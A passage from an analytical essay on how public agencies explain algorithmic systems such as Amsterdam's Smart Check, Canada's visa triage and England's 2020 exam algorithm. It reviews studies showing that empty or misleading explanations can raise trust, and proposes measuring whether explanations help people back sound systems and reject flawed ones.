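Accounts of the pilot's other results conflict. The journalists found that the model flagged more people than caseworkers had and was no better at choosing them. The city reports on its research website that the model appeared to perform better than the old method, with fewer people wrongly flagged, and that the bias analysis was inconclusive.

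Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official responsible, stopped the project in November 2023 because the city could not rule out discrimination. For the previous 20 months, the city had ignored the Participation Council's advice to stop, so the test results probably mattered more than the council's opposition. That month, an outside adviser, Hans de Zwart, had also urged the city to end the project.

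Amsterdam returned the screening to caseworkers, although its own analysis had found that they wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often. Van der Vliet said her group had always considered the existing process discriminatory.

The wider public could read about Smart Check in *Researchworthiness*, an entry in the Algorithm Register on a Dutch government website. In it, the city described the data and the human checks, and claimed that the algorithm treated groups more equally than current practice on almost all sensitive characteristics. The entry, last changed in September 2025, still lists this as an advantage, although it also lists the system as out of use. Residents who supported Smart Check for that reason in 2023 would have relied on a claim that the pilot did not confirm.

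### Canada's visa triage

Canada's immigration department uses software to sort temporary visa applications from people abroad. The software groups applications by complexity and automatically confirms that some applicants are eligible. Only officers refuse applications, and they make the final decision on every one without seeing the rules the software applied.

The government has published a technical review of the system by the National Research Council and an Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a standard questionnaire about risks and safeguards. *Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) compared these documents with applicants' discussions on Reddit.

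The documents are more useful to an auditor than to an applicant. The model is a decision tree, which sorts cases through a series of simple questions. The department kept it because it was easier to explain than the more complex models the reviewers suggested trying. Yet the assessment gives little detail about which facts count or how the software determines a case's complexity. Only nine of its 65 risk questions require a long written answer, and many of the records it mentions are not public.

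On Reddit, applicants tried to work out the criteria from one another's cases. One person described a friend who needed a visa for a layover of about four hours in Canada. The refusal letter cited his finances, though he had reported having 1,500 Canadian dollars for the stay. "Is this not enough?" the person asked. Others wondered whether holding an American visa would speed up the process.

Many posts were about waiting. Official processing times had risen to around 400 days for some applicants, who compared them with other people's actual waits. One pregnant woman wanted her parents with her before her due date in November and worried that another refusal would harm their future chances. The government had rated the system as having "little to no impact" on individuals' rights and freedoms.

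Das and colleagues conclude that applicants lack access to the reasoning behind decisions, and that nationality and family circumstances affect how much of a burden the process is. The evidence for this is fairly thin. Of the 3,227 posts they collected, only about 5% were in the groups they analysed on temporary visas. Das and colleagues do not treat the posts as representative of public opinion, and people who got a visa quickly had less reason to ask for help.

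The study does not show whether any of these applicants had read the government's documents, and they rarely mentioned the software. An officer had refused the man with the layover, so even a complete account of the triage would not have told him how much money was enough. Applicants still had to guess after the disclosure, but there is no evidence that it made them more or less supportive of the system.

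### Opinions formed before any explanation

Most people may never look for an official explanation because they do not know the system exists. In *The Public Algorithms Survey in Allegheny County*, only 8% of residents said they had heard of an algorithm their local government used. The county, which includes Pittsburgh, used algorithms to screen child welfare reports and assess defendants before trial, among other things.

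The figure depends partly on how the question is asked. When residents saw a list of local systems, only 34% said they had heard of none. About half recognised smart traffic lights, and 29% recognised a predictive policing tool. Some people probably know about a system without thinking of it as an algorithm, while others may tick a name just because it sounds familiar.

Most of the 73% who worried about transparency were therefore not thinking of a particular system that they had tried and failed to understand. They were responding to a statement of concern about "black boxes", and being asked whether they agreed with it may also have encouraged them to say yes. Still, support for government use of algorithms depended on the area. It was 71% for transport but only 37% for social services and criminal justice. A benefits agency publishing its first explanation of a scoring system would face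 a sceptical public even if nobody had heard of the system.

Among residents who knew about public algorithms, 48% had heard of them through the news. About a quarter cited their own experience or that of friends or relatives. People who dealt with local government services were 2.8 times as likely to know of an algorithm as those who did not. Non-white residents were more aware of algorithms and more opposed to them than white residents. Experience with public agencies might explain both differences, but the survey data are not enough to confirm this.

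These figures come from a survey run in spring 2021, before ChatGPT was released. It went to volunteers on a research register, and about a fifth of them completed it. Awareness may well have risen since, though the 2025 Detroit survey suggests that many people's opinions of AI remain unsettled.

An agency that explains its system early may therefore reach people before they have an opinion of it, though they will already have opinions about the agency and about algorithms in that field. If it waits, some of its audience will have already read a critical article or received a bad result. Explaining early does not guarantee lasting support, however. The English consultation found broad agreement on the aims, but that agreement did not last beyond results day.

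### Objections that information can and cannot answer

In the three cases, some objections came from misunderstanding, but others were based on accurate information or depended on facts nobody had yet. Supporters of a system often attribute criticism to misunderstanding.

| Objection | What could answer it |
|---|---|
| The exam algorithm lowered poorer students' top grades the most | Figures for each social group |
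| Smart Check uses age as a risk factor | Removing age, then telling people |
| Smart Check may discriminate | A test on real applications |
| Earlier students' results should not limit my grade | A different way of awarding grades |
| Checking everyone's data to find a few frauds is disproportionate | A judgement about privacy and the value of finding fraud |
| Waiting for a visa may keep my parents away from a birth | A faster decision |

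The first objection in the table is largely wrong on the facts. HuffPost UK's *Gavin Williamson Overruled Advice Not To Cancel Exams, Says Ofqual Chair* described poorer teenagers as "disproportionately hit" by the algorithm. But at grades A and A*, the differences between teachers' grades and final grades were larger for better-off students, according to Ofqual's *Annex Q* (2020). At lower grades they were larger for poorer students, so critics could still cite figures to support a version of the claim. The regulators' analyses showed that gaps between groups had not widened, but the Office for Statistics Regulation considered the perception of bias against poorer students a key cause of public dissatisfaction.

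Publicising those analyses earlier might have corrected the mistake, but people could have accepted every figure and still thought it wrong for a struggling school's past results to affect its current students' grades. Ofqual intended its model to avoid worsening existing inequalities, not to reduce them.

It is useful to ask whether a person would still object if the facts favoured the system. Ofqual found that in 51 of 55 A-level subjects, the model's predictions for 2019 were within one grade for more than 90% of students. Amira might be glad to know this, but she could lose a university place over one grade, and she still couldn't earn a better result by taking an exam.

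A person or group may have several objections. After Amsterdam removed age from Smart Check, its Participation Council could still object to the use of personal data and the lack of democratic control. An agency that answers only the factual objection may not change anyone's vote. In the Austrian interviews, counsellor B3 turned against the AMS algorithm because of facts that B3 had understood correctly.

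People's views on who should bear a system's errors also depend partly on their values. Even if Amsterdam told residents exactly how often the model wrongly flagged each group, they would still have to decide which measure of unfairness mattered most. When groups differ in how often their applications need investigation, reducing the gap on one measure can widen it on another.

A missing appeals process is a similar problem, since explaining its absence doesn't give people a way to appeal. England did have an appeals process, and Ofqual relied on it to correct anomalies such as the grades of bright students at schools with poor past results. Ofqual estimated that this problem affected about 0.2% of grades. Taylor wrote that neither appeals nor the autumn exams could make up for the unfairness students felt. Students might have preferred some influence over their grades before receiving them,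 which is close to what procedural justice researchers call process control.

Buszydlik, Altmeyer and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Affordances and Constraints of Explainable AI in Safety-Critical Contexts*, reach a related conclusion about a different welfare-fraud model, which Rotterdam used until 2021. They identified five types of hazard in the whole process around the model and asked how much explanations could have reduced each one. They argue that in many cases explanation techniques can address only a small fraction of the hazards, and that several major ones would have remained even if people had been able to read the model directly.

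### Why contested cases mislead

Researchers and journalists know about these systems largely because something went wrong or because people complained. Suppose agencies disclose 100 systems and the public rejects 10. If journalists investigate 8 of those 10 but only 4 of the other 90, readers will learn about 12 systems, two-thirds of which the public rejected, even though the rejection rate across all 100 was 10%.

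Buszydlik and colleagues counted 674 algorithms in the Dutch register at the end of 2024, including 80 for social welfare, 28 of which were for detecting fraud. Very few have received nearly as much attention as Smart Check. The others should not be counted as accepted, because if most residents have never heard of a system, the absence of protest does not show whether they support it.

The three cases also cannot show what effect the explanations had. English students got their grades on the day Ofqual published its method, so nobody can separate the effect of reading about the algorithm from the effect of losing a university place. In Amsterdam, the explanation followed a national scandal. The Canadian study did not measure anyone's opinion before and after disclosure.

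Whether a system was stopped is also a poor measure of public opinion, because popular systems can be stopped too. Officials ended Smart Check after a disappointing pilot, and a dispute over data protection law halted the AMS algorithm.

A city with a public register of automated systems could get better evidence by selecting several systems before anyone knew which would become controversial, then sending explanations of them to randomly chosen residents. It could survey residents before and after to see whether support changed more among those who received explanations than among those who didn't. The city would have to include systems that had attracted no attention, and survey people subject to the systems' decisions as well as other residents.

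## Whether an explanation should aim at acceptance

More trust in an automated system is an improvement only if the system deserves it, but researchers often treat a rise in trust or support as a success. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) found that people trusted an AI system more when charts of how it worked came with explanations written by a language model, and it reports this as an improvement. A city that tested its explanations on randomly chosen residents would learn whether support had risen, and its officials would probably also call a rise a success.

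### Reasons to aim at acceptance

Public bodies depend on cooperation. The housing-benefit agency can't send an investigator after every claimant who ignores a letter, because forcing people to comply is slow and expensive. Claimants who think a check is legitimate are more likely to send in their documents.

The public can also lose a useful system through a misunderstanding. *What Do We Want From Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)?* (Langer, Oster and colleagues, 2021) reviews more than 100 publications on what different groups want from explanations. Langer and colleagues write that the worst case for organisations that deploy a system is that people reject it even though it works properly. Suppose the housing-benefit score would let officials find the same number of errors with half as many checks, but residents vote it down because of a rumour that it stops payments automatically.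 Many claimants would then face needless checks, which one paragraph explaining the officials' role could have prevented.

In 2021, little evidence supported the belief that explanations increase acceptance. Langer and colleagues list 29 publications that connect the two, but 27 of them had not tested the connection.

Giving reasons is also part of fair procedure. *Characterizing Necessary Losers to Explain Tournaments Solutions* (Contet, Grandi and Mengin, 2026), a mathematical paper on how to tell losing candidates why they lost, notes that explanations matter most to people who get a bad result. *When Explaining Is Governing* (Covarrubias, 2025), an opinion column, argues that governments earn legitimacy by giving reasons people can understand, not by publishing data alone. If so, the agency owes Ines a reason for the check even if the reason makes her angrier.

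An agency that wants acceptance does not have to publish everything. Contet and colleagues describe a distinction from public administration research between "fishbowl transparency", which opens the whole decision-making process to view, and "transparency in rationale", which gives people the reasons for a decision. For the housing-benefit score, fishbowl transparency would mean publishing the minutes of planning meetings, the training data, the code and a record of how officials used each score. Transparency in rationale would mean giving a short statement of why the agency wants the score, why it selected Ines and who is responsible.

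There are several arguments for giving only reasons. Few residents could find what matters to them in thousands of pages, and those who can't read the code may suspect the agency runs different code. Claimants who know the exact weights might game the system. Officials whose meetings are public may be reluctant to ask basic questions about the software or to change their minds. Residents may be disappointed to see how much compromise and guesswork go into an ordinary decision.

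If officials publish only their reasons for a decision, they can invent respectable ones afterwards, and nobody outside can check them. Supporters of this limited approach reply that officials who expect to justify a decision in public will think harder before making it, and that auditors can still inspect the rest. That is reasonable if the auditors are independent and publish their findings. But these arguments are about perceived legitimacy, and people can consider a system legitimate when it isn't.

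### Reasons to judge explanations differently

An agency that judges its explanation by how much support it wins will tend to keep whatever raises support. Suppose it tests two drafts, and the one with a sentence on how often the score selects evicted tenants gets 44% support, while the one without it gets 52%. The agency deletes the sentence. The remaining text is true, but residents no longer learn the fact that mattered most to many of them.

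An explanation can also succeed when people use it to reject a system or part of one. Amsterdam removed age from Smart Check after its Participation Council objected, and B3 voted no after reading the AMS algorithm's weights. Both explanations would count as failures if success were measured by the number of supporters.

Langer and colleagues distinguish two things people want when they want a system to be fair: to be able to assess how fair it is (the "epistemic" part) and for it actually to be fair (the "substantial" part). An explanation can always help with the assessment, but it can make the system fairer only indirectly, if someone notices a fault and fixes it. So if the housing-benefit score is unfair, the twelve pages work well if they let Ines see that, and badly if they raise her rating of its fairness.

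*Why Trust in AI May Be Inevitable* (2025) warns that people who come to trust a language model because of its facile explanations may later ask it for fewer explanations.

Pamuk's *Beyond Transparency* focuses more on what an explanation empowers citizens to do. A letter that tells people what they would have to change helps them get the result they want, but it also gives the state more influence over their private lives. If an algorithm rated a child as at risk, the parents might learn that they should move home or get mental health treatment, and would have little choice but to try. Ines might stay in a damp flat to avoid another change of address.

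Pamuk is also sceptical of publishing technical details, because most people need experts to interpret them, and those experts often work for the companies that build the systems. Allegheny County was unusually open about its algorithm for screening child welfare reports and invited outside evaluations, but researchers then disagreed about whether it was biased. In Pamuk's view, officials never publicly justified their choices to the families most affected.

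Pamuk proposes a system-level justification instead, in which officials would explain in public why they set up the system, what they designed it to optimise, which errors they were willing to accept and who gains or loses. They would have to appeal to values as well as facts, and citizens could reject their reasons and impose consequences. The housing-benefit agency might have to write: "Evicted tenants are 10% of claimants and 60% of the people we check. We consider this acceptable because the checks recover money for other tenants." A resident could dispute the second sentence without knowing any statistics.

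This resembles transparency in rationale, since both give people reasons instead of a mass of data. They differ on what should happen when the reasons fail to convince. An agency that wants acceptance will look for a better way to explain the score. Pamuk would say that residents may have understood the justification, in which case the agency should consider changing or dropping the score.

Even a good justification is not enough to keep algorithmic government legitimate. Grimmelikhuijsen and Meijer (2022), in *Legitimacy of Algorithmic Decision-Making*, argue that there is "no silver bullet" and that legitimacy also requires legal structures, civic participation and closer monitoring.

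### Trust that a system has not earned

Two early experiments suggest that people often can't easily tell a good explanation from an empty one, which makes the worry about persuasion more serious.

*The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (Eiband, Buschek and colleagues, 2019) builds on a 1978 study at a library photocopier. In that study, people were about as willing to let someone go first for an empty reason, "because I have to make copies", as for a real one, at least when the favour was small. Eiband and colleagues asked 30 people with a background in information technology to plan a diet for their mother with a mock app. Ten got no explanations, ten got real ones about calories and nutritional values, and ten got sentences with no content, such as "We need these details because they are necessary for the algorithm."

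Two of the ten people without explanations agreed that they trusted the algorithm, compared with nine of those with empty explanations and all ten with real ones. The app also recommended a salad, even though the mother disliked salad. Nobody without an explanation chose it, but four people in each of the other groups did. The groups were tiny, and little was at stake. Still, eight out of ten people found the scope and content just right for both real and empty explanations.

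Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, tested explanations that had content but misled people. They first asked 47 law students which facts an algorithm should and should not use to predict whether a defendant released on bail would flee or commit a crime. The students clearly favored excluding race and gender, and most wanted the algorithm to use previous jail time and failures to appear in court. The researchers then built a model that used race and gender and ignored the two facts the students wanted.

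Forty-one of the students saw either the model itself or one of three simplified accounts of it, and were asked whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it. That question comes close to measuring support for deployment.

| What students saw | Would trust the model enough to deploy it |
|---|---|
| The model itself | 9.1% |
| An account with race, gender and the two wanted facts | 10% |
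| An account with none of these | 70% |
| An account with the two wanted facts, but not race or gender | 88% |

The last account matched the model's results in 98.2% of cases because other facts about a defendant are correlated with race and gender, so rules based on those facts can closely reproduce the model's predictions. An auditor who only compared results would have approved the account. With about ten students per group, the percentages are rough, but the gap between one in ten and seven or more in ten is too large to be due to chance. Another six students could explore the model from different angles, such as how it treated defendants of different races, and only one of them trusted the model.

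Both experiments predate chatbots that can write a fluent explanation of anything, but more recent evidence is mostly consistent with them. In *When AI Persuades* (2026), people trusted persuasive explanations of wrong answers almost as much as ordinary explanations. Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Without Usefulness*, cite research from 2025 in which users found empty explanations as satisfying as ones they could act on. In their own experiments, language models rather than people read explanations of energy forecasts. Well-written explanations raised the models' confidence without improving their accuracy, and explanations that didn't match the forecast raised confidence about as much. These results may not apply to people.

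Poor explanations do not always increase acceptance. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, in *My, my, how can I resist you?*, asked people to judge whether songs had won or lost the Eurovision Song Contest. Fewer people followed the AI when it gave plausible but bogus explanations than when it gave none, perhaps because most people have their own opinion of a song. Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019), in *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*, found that people underestimated the accuracy of an image-recognition system when its explanations made little sense to them.

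### A sound system and a flawed one

These experiments suggest a stricter standard, under which a good explanation should raise support for a sound system and lower it for a flawed one. Schoeffer and colleagues recommended a similar comparison for trust in lending systems.

*The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations* (2018) proposes a different standard, under which an explanation must communicate effectively, be accurate and truthful enough, and leave people feeling that they have their answer. These requirements are all desirable, but a brochure that included only selected facts could meet them. The empty sentences in the diet app also seem to have given people the feeling of having an answer.

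To apply the stricter standard, the housing-benefit agency could describe two versions of its score that could both fit the same newspaper story. In the sound version, 60% of checks find an error, compared with 30% for claims picked at random, and evicted tenants face no more checks than anyone else. In the flawed version, the score does no better than random selection, and most of the people it selects are evicted tenants.

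The agency then tries two ways of explaining each score. A brochure describes the purpose of the score, the data behind it and the officials who make the final decision. A full account adds how often checks find an error and who gets checked most. Both are truthful about both versions. Chance decides which version residents read about and which explanation they get, if any. Support might look like this:

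| | Sound version | Flawed version | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newspaper story only | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Story and brochure | 65% | 65% | 65% |
| Story and full account | 65% | 35% | 50% |

If the agency tested only the sound version, it could not tell the two explanations apart. If it averaged the results, it would choose the brochure and conclude that the full account had no effect. But the brochure has only made residents more favourable to whatever the agency proposes. A better measure is the share of residents who vote for the sound version or against the flawed one:

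share of well-founded votes = (support for sound + opposition to flawed) ÷ 2

The average for the brochure is (65 + 35) ÷ 2 = 50%, the same as for the newspaper story alone. The average for the full account is (65 + 65) ÷ 2 = 65%.

The agency should also report the two support figures separately. An alarming account that cut support to 40% for the sound version and 10% for the flawed one would also score 65%, but residents would vote down the sound system. With 200 residents in each of the six groups, the margin of error on the difference between the brochure and the full account would be about ±13 points, small enough to detect a difference of 30. Afterwards, the agency would have to tell everyone that it had made up the two versions.

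Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, ran a similarly structured experiment, though about exam answers rather than public systems. High school graduates judged a language model's answers to difficult science and mathematics problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. Each person saw four right answers and four wrong ones, and earned 25 cents for every correct judgement. The researchers randomly assigned participants to five groups of 25.

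| What people saw with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| A case for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| The model's full written reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| A summary of that reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 67.7% | 46.9% |

Much like the brochure, the one-sided case made people more willing to accept both right and wrong answers. Arguments for and against made them accept more of the right answers and fewer of the wrong ones. Palod and colleagues say that no other explanation did this, but by their figures the summary did too, to a smaller extent. Each percentage comes from only about 100 judgements, so differences of around 7 points could easily be due to chance.

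People rated the one-sided case as helpful for understanding the AI 83% of the time, compared with 72% for the arguments on both sides. An agency that asked residents which explanation they found most helpful might well choose the one that was worst at helping them notice a mistake.

### Who decides what is a flaw

People disagree about whether a scoring system is sound, so their judgments can't be marked against a correct answer as in an exam. One resident may think it sensible to count changes of address, while another may think this punishes people for being evicted. A third may object to scoring claimants at all. If the researchers decide which version of the system is flawed, they could end up calling an explanation "good" because it makes residents vote as the researchers would.

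Researchers could avoid some of this by starting with faults that hardly anyone would defend, such as a score that works no better than chance or an appeals office that never replies. They could also follow Lakkaraju and Bastani, who asked people what a model should not use before showing them one. But the law students who agreed that a model should not use race or gender would probably not agree about changes of address.

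Pamuk argues that such standards have to come from politics, because existing law doesn't settle them. In Pamuk's account, England's exam algorithm broke no anti-discrimination law, yet the public condemned it for favouring private schools. By this argument, an elected council or a citizens' jury could set the standards for the housing-benefit score before anyone writes an explanation. For example, it could limit the share of checks that turn up nothing, though some residents would still disagree with the limit it chose.

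The best reply to the objection is to judge each resident's vote by that resident's own standard instead of a common one. Before the explanation, researchers would ask each resident what they would and wouldn't accept, then check whether the resident's vote fits that answer. Suppose the agency's score counts changes of address. Of 100 residents, 50 say a score must not count them and 50 don't mind. After reading only the newspaper story, 25 people in each group vote yes. After a good explanation, 10 of those who object vote yes, as do 40 of those who don't mind.

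Total support is 50% both times, but the number of people whose vote fits their own standard has risen from 50 to 80. A brochure that brought the number of supporters in each group to 35 would have raised total support to 70% and left the number of fitting votes at 50.

This measure is also incomplete. People may not know what they object to until they see it, and B3 might not have thought to mention care duties in advance. An explanation can also change people's standards, for instance if it includes the argument that every method of selection is unfair to somebody. Researchers could ask about standards again afterwards and report any change, but they could not easily tell whether a resident had reconsidered or been swayed by clever wording. The resident who objects to scoring claimants at all could vote against even the sound version and still be consistent with that standard, so the agency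 would have no grounds for calling the vote a misunderstanding.
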